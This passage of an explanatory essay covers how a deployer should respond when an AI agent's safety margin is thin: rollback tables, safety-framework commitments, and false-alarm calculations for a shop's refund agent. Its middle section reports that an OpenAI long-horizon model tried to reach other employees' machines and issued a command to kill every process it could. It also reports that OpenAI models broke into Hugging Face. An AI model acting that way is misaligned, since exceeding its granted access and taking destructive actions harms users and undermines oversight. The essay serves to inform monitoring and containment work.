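| Safety factor still below 1 after a retest | Add safeguards, such as a second automatic check on payments and addresses |
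| Observed failure rate above the limit of 20 | Roll back to the last version that passed |
| Rollback fails, or a single case in the category reserved for the gravest harms | Withdraw the agent |

With a safety factor of 1.3, the shop is in the second row. Under Measure 4.2 of the EU code, a developer has to act even earlier, when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Possible responses range from restricting a model to recalling it.

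Each response to a thin margin creates a system that nobody has tested. Srivastava writes that "every intervention is a new claim", which needs its own evidence. A second payment check may block bad refunds but also lead staff to trust it and stop reviewing the refunds it lets through. Rolling back to an earlier version may bring back a jailbreak vulnerability that the update fixed, and the agent will still have the notes it wrote since the update. The provider may also have retired the old model. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT‑4o within about a day because it still had the weights, but the shop would depend on its provider to do this.

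AI developers often don't commit to specific responses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve developers it graded used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who made the final decision, and some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The company has since rewritten that policy. Developers may have good reasons to revise such rules as they learn more, but outsiders can judge a revision only if they can see what changed and why. The EU code requires a log of changes for this purpose.

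### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used several of these responses in sequence. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained to work on difficult tasks for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered.

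OpenAI then turned the failures into new, deliberately difficult tests, because a useful test has to resemble real tasks in kind and in length. It trained the model to be less likely to take unwanted actions without permission, and added monitoring that looks at whole sequences of actions instead of each action alone. It also let users see more of what the model was doing and gave them more control over it. After testing these changes, OpenAI restored limited access.

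Two of the incidents that OpenAI rated as low in severity were near misses. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, began to explore the same user's other machines, and then tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

The case is good evidence for starting with restricted access, since the failures appeared while a limited group of staff was using the model. OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. However, such tests cover failures that have already happened, and this model's failures were new. OpenAI published the account on 20 July and disclosed the next day that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Whether or not the same model was involved,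 restoring access did not guarantee that the company had found every way its models could fail.

More incidents led to stricter rules. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks as reasons it had become more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training, including before release. Both were event triggers that nobody could have predicted from a calendar.

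A plan for a pause should also state the condition for ending it. For example, the shop could require staff to approve refunds until a test of the repaired agent gives a safety factor of at least 1.5. Without such a condition, the shop may end the pause because of pressure to restore the service.

### False alarms and late action

A stricter rule leaves fewer unsafe agents running but restricts safe ones more often. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and call this tradeoff an open problem. For the shop, the probability of each error can be calculated from the Poisson distribution.

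Under the shop's rule, staff must approve every refund if a test of 100,000 tasks finds 13 or more harmful actions, because the safety factor then falls below 1. An agent whose true rate is 4 per 100,000 would almost never trigger the rule. An agent with a thinner margin, whose rate stays at 9, would trigger it in about one test in eight, although it is well within the limit of 20. With a test every two weeks, that is about three false alarms a year. If the true rate were 25, which is over the limit, a test would fail to trigger the rule only about three times in a thousand.

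Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs. Restricting the agent is worthwhile if

chance that the agent is over its limit × cost of acting late > cost of the restriction

If the shop considered every failure rate equally plausible before the test, a safety factor of exactly 1 means a 5% chance that the true rate is above the limit. The rule therefore suits a shop for which acting late costs about twenty times as much as a needless restriction, say £40,000 against £2,000. If acting late would cost a hundred times as much, as it might with leaked addresses, the shop should act when that chance reaches 1%, so it should calculate the safety factor from a 99% upper bound.

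With 9 failures, the chance that the agent was over its limit when tested is only 0.5%, so restricting it was not worthwhile then. After two weeks of the fastest growth in the table, the chance would be about 6%, just over the 5% threshold, which is another reason to retest on time.

False alarms also make people less careful. Staff who have approved thousands of harmless refunds will start to approve them without looking, and managers who have seen three needless restrictions may ignore the fourth. The shop can reduce this risk by taking drastic steps only when a second test confirms the result. If the true rate stays at 9 and the tests are independent, two false alarms in a row happen only about 1.5% of the time. The restriction should stay in place during the second test so that a real failure doesn't continue in the meantime. One named person should be able to impose the restriction on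 the same day, without first persuading the team that runs the agent.
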